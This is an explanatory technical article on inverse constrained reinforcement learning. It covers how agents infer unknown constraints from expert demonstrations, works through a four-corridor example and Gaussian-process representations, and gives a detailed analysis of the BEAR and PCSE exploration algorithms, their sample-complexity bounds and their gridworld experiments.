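# Reducing uncertainty about learned constraints by exploration, expert queries and online updates

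## What constraint uncertainty is and what can reduce it

Constraint learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent works out what it must not do, usually from the behaviour of someone who already respects the rules. For example, a driver merging onto a motorway leaves a longer gap in the rain than on a dry day, and an agent can learn about this unwritten rule by observing the driving. But behaviour seldom points to a single rule, because many different constraints would have produced the same merges. *Constraint uncertainty* is the range of constraints that remain plausible given the evidence so far. An agent can avoid whatever any plausible constraint forbids, at some loss of performance, or it can gather evidence that narrows the range.

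### The decision problem and its inverse

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, collects reward, and improves its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Adding constraints gives a constrained Markov decision process. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, c, \epsilon, \mu_0, \gamma).$$

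Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the states and actions, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The cost function $c(s,a)$ is never negative and counts violations. The budget $\epsilon$ limits total cost, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

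$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out any cost on any run that could happen. With $\epsilon > 0$ it is soft, and the policy may occasionally enter a costly state as long as the average cost stays within the budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend soft constraints for noisy environments, where even a careful expert sometimes incurs a cost.

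Two policies can have the same average cost but different chances of a collision in any given run. Suppose each collision costs 1, the budget for average cost is 0.1 and there is no discounting. A policy that collides once in 10% of runs meets the budget exactly, and so does one that collides ten times in 1% of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) therefore also allows a constraint on the probability itself, for example that the agent stays in a safe region for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, and shows that the two forms are not equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the accumulated cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. A claim that an algorithm is "safe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which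 constraint it refers to.

All of this assumes that somebody can write $c$ down. When nobody can, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer it from an expert's behavior. Given a known reward and the expert's demonstrations, ICRL looks for cost functions under which the expert's policy would be optimal. Together, these functions form the feasible cost set. Liu and colleagues describe a typical algorithm, which computes the best policy under its current estimate of the constraint and compares that policy with the expert's. Where the policy gains reward by going somewhere the expert never goes, the algorithm marks that place as forbidden. It repeats these steps until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

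Knowing the reward helps distinguish constraints from preferences. An expert who avoids a street may dislike it or may be barred from it, and if the reward is unknown too, the demonstrations fit either explanation. The difference matters once conditions change. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path explains this as well as a prohibition does. If the detour's reward then falls to 8, an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, which it values at 8.5, while an agent that learned the constraint still avoids it.

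### Four corridors

Four corridors, 4, 5, 6 and 8 steps long, lead from a start to a goal. Each step reduces the reward by one unit, so shorter corridors are better. Some corridors may be off limits. The expert knows which ones are and takes the 6-step corridor.

The expert took the 6-step corridor, so that corridor is permitted. An optimal expert would have taken the 4-step or 5-step corridor if either were permitted, so an agent that knows the lengths can infer that both are forbidden. The agent learns nothing about the 8-step corridor, because the expert would have ignored it whether or not it was permitted.

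Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm on the inference that any trajectory obeying the known constraints and outperforming an optimal demonstration must break an unknown constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a version for short sequences of actions. In their version, an agent starts from a state the expert visited, takes other actions for $H$ steps, and then follows the best continuation the constraints allow. If the total value exceeds the expert's from that state, at least one of those $H$ steps broke the constraint. If none had, the whole trajectory would be permitted and better than the expert's, which contradicts the expert's optimality.

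The inference depends on how close to optimal the expert's demonstrations are. Chou and colleagues also treat demonstrations whose cost may be up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum. Only trajectories whose cost is below the demonstrated cost divided by $1+\delta$ are then certain to be unsafe. With $\delta = 0.25$, the threshold in the corridors is $6/1.25 = 4.8$ steps. The 4-step corridor is still certainly forbidden, but the 5-step one no longer is, because the expert may have been careless.

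The *hypothesis class* is the set of constraints the learner can consider, which here is every possible set of forbidden corridors. The *version space* is the subset of that class consistent with every observation so far.

| What the agent has learned (lines add up) | Forbidden sets that survive |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 |
| The optimal expert used the 6-step corridor | 8 |
| One unused corridor has 4 steps | 4 |
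| Another has 5 steps | 2: {4, 5} and {4, 5, 8} |
| The last has 8 steps | 2 |
| The expert's answer about the 8-step corridor | 1 |

An agent that does not know the corridors' lengths sees three unused corridors, each of which may be forbidden or just long. This leaves eight possible combinations of forbidden and allowed corridors. Measuring the lengths reduces the count to two, so learning how the environment works provides evidence about constraints, even though the lengths are not themselves rules. Errors in what the agent learns can also mislead it. If it mistakes the 8-step corridor for a 5-step one, it will wrongly conclude that the corridor is forbidden.

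Zhang and colleagues applied this idea using a model of the dynamics fitted to expert data alone. They perturbed the expert's actions inside the model, without carrying them out in the real environment, and treated the perturbed runs that received more reward than the expert's as examples of forbidden behaviour. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one (shared area divided by combined area). Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method, ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had data from policies that may have broken the constraint. The proof assumes the true dynamics and a globally optimal expert, so with a learned model, extra reward only strongly suggests that a run broke the constraint.

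### The price of caution

Now someone blocks the 6-step corridor. A *conservative policy* treats anything not known to be permitted as forbidden. One surviving hypothesis forbids the 8-step corridor, so the conservative agent stops. A single answer from the expert, that the 8-step corridor is allowed, lets it continue.

The *loss from caution* is the difference between what the conservative policy earns and what the best policy under the true constraint would earn. Suppose the goal is worth 20. While the 6-step corridor is open, the conservative agent earns 14, which is the most any permitted policy can earn, so the loss is zero. After the blockage the agent earns nothing, and the loss is 12 if the 8-step corridor is in fact allowed and zero if it is forbidden. An agent that gives these two hypotheses equal odds can expect to gain 6 by asking which is true, whereas asking before the blockage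 would have gained it nothing.

A robot that must stay safe under every constraint that has not been ruled out often cannot do its task at all. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, note that the region guaranteed safe under all of these constraints can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, leaving no route to the goal inside it. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no useful movement is guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations happened to press against each of the many obstacles.

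Many ICRL methods avoid the standstill by committing to one hypothesis. Forbidding everything the expert never visited explains any set of demonstrations, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial solution, so methods usually prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. In the corridor example that constraint is {4, 5}, and the agent enters the 8-step corridor as soon as the 6-step one closes. This may be the right choice, but preferring small constraints is a convention for choosing among hypotheses that fit the demonstrations, and it adds no evidence for the one chosen.

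### Why more demonstrations may settle nothing

If the expert is optimal, a hundred more walks down the 6-step corridor leave the version space exactly where it was.

How strongly repeated demonstrations support a constraint depends on an assumption about how noisily the expert chooses, which the demonstrations barely test. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, assume that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. Applied to the corridors with one unit of reward per step, that model has the expert taking a permitted 8-step corridor about 12% of the time. A hundred walks without a single such choice would then have a probability of roughly three in a million, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the corridor is forbidden. If the expert is twice as sensitive to reward, that probability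 rises to 16%, and the same walks are hardly evidence at all. In a trial with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid, McPherson and colleagues report that the algorithm's sixth choice of constraint was wrong. It missed the true constraints outside the demonstrated area and picked a place right on that area's boundary.

Varied demonstrations reduce uncertainty more, but only up to a point. Chou and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, which gives $2^{25}$ (about 33.6 million) possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations with different starts and goals cut the number to 256 if the learner only marks visited cells as safe. When the learner also used the inference from lower-cost trajectories, 11,648 sets remained after one demonstration, 48 after two, 12 after three and 3 after four. No further demonstration on that grid could separate the last three, whatever its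 start and goal, because no lower-cost path passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

They also prove that if the system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, the states that demonstrations can show to be certainly unsafe lie within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region. States deeper inside remain uncertain because any path to them must first cross the edge, and that crossing alone would explain why the expert did not take the path.

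A related ambiguity is which set of states the learned constraint describes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states where failure has happened (the car has hit the tree) from the larger set where it has become inevitable (the car is too close and too fast to stop). An expert behaves the same way when avoiding either set, so safe demonstrations cannot reveal which set the expert is avoiding, and the paper shows that ICRL recovers the larger one. That set depends on the car's brakes, so the learned constraint forbids safe states when applied to a car with better brakes and permits states where failure is inevitable when applied to a car with worse brakes.

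### Two ways to represent what is unknown

One way to represent constraint uncertainty is to keep the set of surviving hypotheses. The learner starts with the whole hypothesis class and deletes any hypothesis that an observation contradicts. Each option is then permitted by all survivors, forbidden by all, or in dispute. In the corridors these groups are {6}, {4, 5} and {8}. The disputed options form the region of disagreement, which is the natural place to ask questions. The set of survivors can be infinite. Chou and colleagues (2020) describe obstacles as unions of boxes with unknown edges, compute all the edge positions that fit the demonstrations, and spread a probability over them. An update removes the probability from positions that no longer fit and rescales the rest. Because deletion is permanent, one wrong answer can eliminate the true constraint. The learner also cannot find a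 true constraint that lies outside its hypothesis class.

The other representation is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Let $g(x)$ be an unknown constraint function, with $x$ permitted where $g(x) \le 0$. A Gaussian process gives $g$ a normal distribution at every point, with a mean and a variance, and a covariance function $k(x,x')$ fixes how strongly the values at two points go together. Starting from a mean of zero, and after measurements $y$ at points $X$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the mean and variance are

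$$m(x) = k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1} y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1} k(X,x),$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the measured points and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, one exact measurement cuts the variance half a unit away from 1 to 0.22, and two units away only to 0.98. The measured values $y$ do not appear in $v(x)$, so for a given $k$ an agent can work out how much a measurement would teach it before making it. Mean and variance together give the probability that a point is permitted: with mean $-1$ it is about 98% if the standard deviation is 0.5, and only 69% if it is 2. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses such probabilities to plan movements that satisfy the unknown constraint with a chosen probability. Everything depends on $k$. If the real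 constraint changes more abruptly than $k$ supposes, the variance comes out too small and the agent is overconfident.

### Where new evidence comes from

*Exploration* means acting to learn how the environment responds. In the corridor example, this is how the agent learns how long the corridors are. Yue and colleagues point out that many ICRL methods assume a known model of the environment, or one they can query about any state and action, but in practice an agent often has to travel to a state to find out what happens there.

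A *requested demonstration* is one whose circumstances the learner picks. For example, the learner can close the 6-step corridor and ask the expert to reach the goal. The expert then either takes the 8-step corridor or stays put, and both outcomes settle the question. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) argues that existing methods waste effort because people supply demonstrations without regard to what the learner is unsure of. Its algorithm chooses the start and the goal so that the expert's path is likely to press against the constraint where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.

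The agent can also ask the expert a question and get an *answer*, such as a yes or no about the 8-step corridor. The expert doesn't have to walk the corridor, but answering still takes the expert's time, and the agent has to know what to ask.

*Measurements in operation* come from the agent's own sensors while it does its job. Exploration measures properties of the environment, such as a length, whereas these sensors detect the constraint itself, such as an obstacle or a weak floor. The 2020 planner of Chou and colleagues plans a route that is safe with a specified probability, updates its belief with any constraint data it senses on the way, and plans again. If nearby states are known to have similar safety values, a measurement at one state can also certify its neighbours as safe, which lets the agent expand the safe set step by step.

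### Violations while learning

A violation is an action or state that breaks the true constraint, whether or not the learner knew it. Some methods allow violations during learning and guarantee only a good constraint or policy at the end. Zhang and colleagues object that most ICRL does this, because it explores online before the constraint is known. Such violations may be harmless in a simulator but can do harm on a physical robot.

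Mestres and colleagues note that common algorithms for ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, where the cost is observable, also generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. At each update, their own method picks the change closest to the one that would most improve reward, subject to a condition that keeps the policy near or inside the permitted set. If the starting policy is safe, then over $K$ updates the constraint value exceeds its limit by no more than a small margin, with probability at least $1-K\bar{\delta}$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the chance of failure allowed per update. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a thousand updates needs $\bar{\delta} = 0.00001$. This is practical because the number of trial runs per update grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar{\delta}$. Mestres and colleagues used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot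 and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar guarantee by requiring the policy to satisfy the constraint in every one of a finite set of sampled dynamics models. The guarantee holds with high probability when Gaussian processes represent the dynamics. The constraint is on expected accumulated cost, so single runs may still exceed the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the stricter case in which the constraint must hold with probability 1, even during training.

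Methods that rule out violations all need something to start from, such as a policy already known to be safe, a safe region near which the constraint changes smoothly, or an expert to ask. The corridor example shows why, because every observation so far is consistent with the 8-step corridor being forbidden, so the agent cannot try it without risking a violation. The agent must either accept that risk or find out some other way whether the corridor is allowed.

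## Exploring an unknown environment to infer constraints: the BEAR and PCSE algorithms

Measuring the corridors in the four-corridor example cut eight possible constraints to two. Many ICRL methods avoid such measurement by assuming a known model or a simulator. Others have the agent explore with a policy that is as random as the task allows (maximum-entropy exploration), so that it keeps trying actions it has rarely chosen. Yue and colleagues object that this randomness ignores where the agent's estimates are poor. The agent can spend most of its time trying variations in places where its estimates are already good.

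BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) and PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) send the agent where the inferred constraint could still have the largest error. The paper that introduced them appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### The model: active exploration for rewards

Both algorithms adapt AceIRL, a 2022 method for inferring rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi) illustrates the problem with an agent standing where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. An expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer carrots to the treasure at the end of another path, or may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The agent has to walk the paths to find out which explanation is right.

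AceIRL keeps an uncertainty for each state and action, which shrinks as visits accumulate. In its simpler, greedy version, it treats this uncertainty as if it were a reward and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy that would collect the most of it. The agent follows that policy for a while, updates its estimates, and repeats until no policy could collect much uncertainty from the starting state. For tasks of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards up to $R_{\max}$ and a target error $\eta$, the number of samples grows at most as

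$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\, S A}{\eta^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A learner that could query a simulator anywhere, and sampled it evenly, has a bound of the same order. In this worst-case sense, having to walk to each state costs nothing extra.

The full version of AceIRL plans exploration using the predicted uncertainty that will remain after the next batch. It also ignores policies that can no longer be optimal, since errors that affect only those policies do no harm. BEAR adapts the greedy version to constraints, and PCSE adds the restriction to plausibly optimal policies.

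### The feasible cost set

To use either idea, an agent needs to know which cost functions fit a given expert in a given environment. Let $V^r(s)$ be the discounted reward the expert collects from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^r(s,a)$ be the reward from taking action $a$ once and then following the expert. The *reward advantage* is the difference,

$$A^r(s,a) = Q^r(s,a) - V^r(s).$$

Define $V^c$ and $Q^c$ in the same way for cost. Yue and colleagues then sort every state and action into three cases:

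- The expert takes the action. Its long-run cost equals the expert's: $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$.
- The expert does not take the action, although it would earn more ($A^r > 0$). It must cost more than the expert's choice: $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$.
- The expert does not take the action, and it would earn no more ($A^r \le 0$). There is no evidence against it, and the set includes only cost functions with $Q^c(s,a) \le V^c(s)$.

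Suppose the expert's action in some state is worth 5 and three alternatives are worth 5.4, 5 and 4.7. Only the alternative worth 5.4 gets a cost. The preprint's introduction to these cases also treated a path that ties with the expert's as a violation, which contradicted its formal statement. Yue and colleagues corrected this on their poster for the published version, where a path that ties may or may not break a constraint.

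The second case is obvious for a hard constraint, since an optimal expert would have taken a better action if it had no cost. For a soft constraint, suppose that the expert has some budget left over and that an action with higher reward exists. The expert could then take that action with a small probability and get more reward without exceeding the budget, so the original policy was not optimal. An optimal expert who passes up a better action must therefore have used the whole budget, and taking that action would exceed it.

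For soft constraints, the argument also requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. An expert who mixes a low-cost action with a high-cost one reveals only their average cost. This requirement excludes many realistic cases, because the best policy under a soft constraint often has to randomise to meet the budget exactly.

The third case follows the usual convention of preferring the smallest constraint. With a hard constraint, an action gets a cost of zero unless there is evidence against it. Without this convention, the definition of the feasible cost set would allow any cost on the action worth 4.7.

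An explicit formula follows from the three cases. The long-run cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of what comes next, so $c = Q^c - \gamma P V^c$. The cases require $Q^c - V^c$ to have the same sign as $A^r$ wherever $A^r$ is not zero, which is the same as writing $Q^c = V^c + A^r\zeta$ for some non-negative function $\zeta(s,a)$. Substituting gives

$$c(s,a) = A^r(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

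With a hard constraint, the expert never incurs a cost, so $V^c = 0$ and the cost is just $A^r\zeta$. In the example, the action worth 5.4 has cost $0.4\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ can be any positive number, so the data determine where the cost lies but not how large it is. The action worth 4.7 has a negative advantage, so $\zeta$ must be zero there because costs cannot be negative.

### How errors about the world become errors about the constraint

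An agent that has to explore does not know $P$ or the expert's policy $\pi^E$. It estimates $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ as the fraction of times that taking $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$, and $\hat\pi^E(a|s)$ as the fraction of its visits to $s$ in which the expert chose $a$. Errors in these estimates can remove a constraint from the inferred set, by making the 5.4 action appear to be worth 4.9, or add one that the evidence does not support, by making the 4.7 action appear to be worth 5.1.

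To measure the damage, take any cost function in the true feasible set and build an estimated one with the same $\zeta$ and $V^c$, but with the estimated transitions and advantages. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$|c - \hat c| \;\le\; \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| \;+\; \big|A^r - \hat A^r\big|\,\zeta .$$

The first term comes from misjudging where an action leads, and so what costs follow it. The second comes from misjudging how an action's reward compares with the expert's. That comparison has two sources of error of its own:

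$$\big|A^r - \hat A^r\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(\hat P-P)\hat V^r\big| \;+\; \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)PV^r\big| .$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter (ten when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9), and small errors add up over those steps.

Two more facts turn this into a bound the agent can track. The values cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for reward and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for cost, where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest one-step reward and cost. And $\zeta$ cannot exceed $C_{\max}/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest non-zero size of any reward advantage. Yue and colleagues then apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of $N$ bounded samples strays from its true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the cost of each state and action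 after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\ell_k / 2N_k}\,, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sigma = \frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{\alpha} + 1-\gamma\right).$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of times the agent has visited that state and action so far, and $\ell_k = \log(36\,SA\,N_k^2/\delta)$ grows very slowly. The error also can't exceed $C_{\max}$, so the error bound $C_k(s,a)$ is the smaller of the two limits. Since $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, the bound differs between state-action pairs only because the agent has tried some more often than others.

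### BEAR

BEAR aims to ensure two things with probability at least $1-\delta$. First, every cost function in the true feasible set should have a counterpart in the estimated set whose long-run cost under the optimal policies differs by at most $\eta$, so that the agent doesn't miss a possible constraint. Second, every cost function in the estimated set should have an equally close counterpart in the true set, so that the agent doesn't keep impossible constraints. An error in one-step cost can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in long-run cost, so BEAR meets this target if every $C_k(s,a)$ is smaller than $\eta(1-\gamma)$.

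The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Replace the task's reward with $C_k(s,a)$ and use any reinforcement learning method to find the policy $\pi_k$ that would collect the most of it.
2. Follow $\pi_k$ for a fixed number of episodes, recording for each action where it led and, in each state, what the expert would do there.
3. Add the new observations to the counts and recompute $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$.
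4. Recompute the error bound for every state and action.
5. Stop if the largest bound, divided by $1-\gamma$, is at most $\eta$. Otherwise return to step 1.

BEAR differs from simply preferring unfamiliar actions because it plans ahead in step 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to go down a long, familiar hallway to a poorly known room, but BEAR's policy does so because of the uncertainty about the room.

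### PCSE

BEAR has to learn about every state and action, including those a good policy would never use. PCSE searches only among policies that pass two tests. The cost test keeps policies whose estimated long-run cost exceeds the lowest achievable by at most $4\eta_k$ plus an allowance for the budget, where $\eta_k$ is the current error. The reward test keeps policies whose estimated reward exceeds that of the estimated best safe policy by at least a margin $\mathfrak{R}_k$, which shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. High rewards matter because a constraint can be inferred only where violating it would increase the reward.

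PCSE searches this set for the policy with the largest total error bound. It represents each policy by its *occupancy measure* $\rho(s,a)$, the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Total reward, total cost and total error bound are weighted sums of $\rho$, so the search becomes a linear program that maximises $\sum \rho(s,a)\,C(s,a)$, where $C(s,a)$ is the error bound, subject to one limit on cost and one on reward. PCSE solves it by alternating gradient steps on $\rho$ and on a penalty weight for each limit, then computes the exploration policy as $\pi(a|s) = \rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. The largest total error bound among the remaining policies becomes the new $\eta_k$, and exploration ends once $\eta_k$ falls below the target.

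The reward test is the weakest part of the theory in the preprint. The margin is

$$\mathfrak{R}_k = \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|P-\hat P\|_\infty + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\pi^*-\hat\pi^*\|_\infty ,$$

which depends on the true transitions $P$ and the true best safe policy $\pi^*$. The agent knows neither, so a working version has to put something else in their place. The margin is also very large at first. With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, yet the first term alone exceeds 10 until the transition error falls below about 0.056. Until then, no policy can pass. The accompanying proof establishes that any policy that passes truly earns at least as much as the best safe policy. The algorithm needs the reverse, a guarantee that the best safe policy always passes.

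### The two guarantees

For BEAR, Yue and colleagues prove that the number of samples is at most of order

$$n_{\text{BEAR}} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\eta^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a technicality for very small $\sigma$. The product $SA$ appears because the agent has to learn about each state and action separately. The $\eta^2$ is the usual price of averaging, by which half the error takes four times the data. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ converts one-step errors into long-run ones, and $\sigma^2$ contains another $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ as well as $1/\alpha^2$. If some action is only slightly better than the expert's, the agent needs very accurate estimates to notice.

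BEAR stops only when the bound is small everywhere, but the formula for the number of steps this takes has no factor for how hard each state is to reach. The preprint's proof adds up the visits that each state-action pair needs but omits the extra visits an agent makes to easily reached states on its way to remote ones. If a door opens once in a million tries, learning about the room behind it takes far more steps than the formula allows. The result is best read as applying to environments where the agent can easily reach every state. AceIRL handles hard-to-reach states better because its stopping rule weights the uncertainty at each state by how likely the agent is to reach it.

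PCSE has the smaller of two bounds, BEAR's and

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(6\eta_{K-1}+\epsilon)^2\, S A}{\beta^2\,\eta_K^2},$$

where $K$ is the final round, $\epsilon$ is the constraint's budget, and $\beta$ is the smallest gap in long-run cost between a worse action and the best one. A large gap makes the constraint easy to see. Take a hard constraint and suppose that the last round improved the error only slightly, so that $\eta_{K-1}\approx\eta_K$. The expression reduces to $36\,\sigma^2 SA/\beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.5$ this is $144\,\sigma^2 SA$, compared with $10{,}000\,\sigma^2 SA$ for BEAR at a discount of 0.9 and a target error of 0.1. The advantage shrinks if the agent explores for a long time between updates, because $\eta_{K-1}$ is then much larger than $\eta_K$. In the extreme, PCSE ends up sampling everything evenly.

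### Numbers in the bound

Take a discount of 0.9, maximum reward and cost of 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1, 100 state-action pairs and a target error of 0.1. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{0.9}{0.01}\left(\frac{3.9}{0.1}+0.1\right) = 3{,}519 .$$

Nearly all of this (3,510) comes from the comparison with the expert's reward. Misjudging which costs follow an action contributes only 9. The agent has to bring each $C_k(s,a)$ down to $0.1 \times (1-0.9) = 0.01$, which takes

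$$N = \frac{\sigma^2\,\ell}{2\times 0.01^2} \approx 62\text{ billion}\times \ell$$

visits to each pair. For a 95% guarantee the logarithmic factor $\ell$ is about 69, so the total is about 4.3 trillion visits per pair, or 430 trillion steps for all 100. Changing one number at a time gives a feel for the formula:

| Change to the example | Visits needed per pair |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 trillion |
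| Target error 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 1.0 trillion |
| Smallest advantage 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 160 billion |
| Discount 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 47 million |
| Discount 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 7.7 quintillion |

The experiments used far fewer than 430 trillion steps. Yue and colleagues ran six exploration strategies on four small grids with five random seeds each, 120 runs in all, on a desktop computer. Each round of exploration was one episode of at most 50 steps. At a million steps per second, a single run of 430 trillion steps would take almost 14 years, and that number of steps was calculated for 100 state-action pairs, while these grids have 392. The learned policies still came to perform about as well as the expert.

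The bound is loose for three reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible outcomes, but a move on these grids goes as intended at least 95% of the time. The smallest advantage sets the requirement for every action, even those that beat the expert by a wide margin. The target is also much stricter than good performance requires, since an agent can copy the expert once it knows which tempting actions to avoid, long before it has estimated every cost to within 0.01.

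The bound establishes that the process ends after a finite number of steps and shows what makes a problem harder. But it has the same order as the bound Yue and colleagues derive for sampling a simulator evenly, so it cannot show that BEAR beats a simpler strategy. Nobody has proved that this many samples are necessary, either (the preprint leaves lower bounds to future work). The evidence for strategic exploration therefore comes from the experiments.

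With these constants, $C_k(s,a)$ would stay at its cap of 1 until the agent had tried the pair $(s,a)$ about 310 million times. In a run of any practical length, BEAR's exploration reward would therefore be 1 everywhere and would not guide the agent. A working version has to use a smaller $\sigma$ or drop the cap, and its exploration reward then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The theorem justifies this kind of reward in principle but does not cover the modified version.

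### Gridworlds and a maze

Each of the four gridworlds is a 7 by 7 map. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move in eight directions, but each move has a 0.05 probability of failing and sending it in a random direction. The target is in the upper right corner of three maps and the upper left corner of the fourth. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and incurs a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden cell. It does not see the costs, but it has access to an expert trained with them.

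Yue and colleagues compare BEAR and PCSE with random exploration, maximum-entropy exploration, an $\epsilon$-greedy strategy (usually taking the action that looks best, sometimes a random one) and an upper-confidence-bound strategy (taking the action whose value could plausibly be highest). They track discounted reward, discounted cost, and the similarity between the inferred and true constraints. They measure similarity with weighted generalised intersection over union, which ranges from −1 to 1. A perfect match scores 1, and constraints that do not overlap at all score below zero.

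PCSE needed the fewest samples, but all six strategies ended with similar performance. On maps this small, the choice of strategy mainly affected how quickly the agent learned. Yue and colleagues report on their ICML poster that PCSE outperformed six baselines.

On two of the four maps, the similarity score levelled off below 1 because the agent identified only the forbidden cells that block a faster route to the target. It assigned no cost to the others, since entering them would not have increased the expert's reward. These cells fall under the third case of the feasible cost set, where the convention of choosing the smallest explanation sets the cost to zero. The true constraint on these maps therefore lies outside the set that BEAR and PCSE estimate, and no amount of exploration would recover it. The accuracy guarantee covers only what could be inferred under the same convention with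 full knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy.

The Point Maze tests PCSE in a continuous space. The agent controls a ball on a map 5 metres across. It pushes the ball in one of eight directions at each step, and has up to 500 steps to get it within half a metre of a target. One square metre of the map is forbidden. The ball never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the agent can't count visits directly. Instead, it fits a model of how densely its past states fill the space, and multiplies the density at a point by the number of observations to get a *pseudo-count*. The preprint maps the constraint that PCSE inferred and plots reward and cost during training, but doesn't report a similarity score. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, so the maze demonstrates empirically that the idea extends to continuous spaces.

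### What exploration demands of the expert and the environment

In each state the agent visits, it observes an action drawn from the expert's policy. Recorded demonstrations provide much less, because they cover only the expert's own routes, and BEAR deliberately explores elsewhere. Someone must therefore be available to tell the agent what the expert would do in states the expert never enters. One answer per state is enough if the expert always acts the same way there, which means at most 49 answers on each grid, but a randomising expert has to answer many times in the same state. An expert who is available to do this could often tell the agent directly whether an action is permitted, which might require far fewer questions.

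In some states every action breaks the constraint, so the expert has no policy to report there. Yue and colleagues leave such states out of the analysis. An exploring agent can still enter one, since it doesn't yet know which states to avoid.

Both algorithms enter forbidden states while learning. To learn that a forbidden shortcut would have been faster, the agent has to find out where the shortcut leads, and BEAR does this by taking it repeatedly. PCSE goes further because its reward test favours policies that earn more than the best safe policy, and any policy that truly does so breaks the constraint. Its cost test limits the damage only later on. With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum cost of 1, the initial error of 10 allows an excess cost of 40, while the worst possible policy accumulates a cost of 10, so the test excludes no policy at first. These violations rule out both algorithms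 for a physical robot near people. Exploring without violations requires different algorithms, such as ActSafe and SOOPER.

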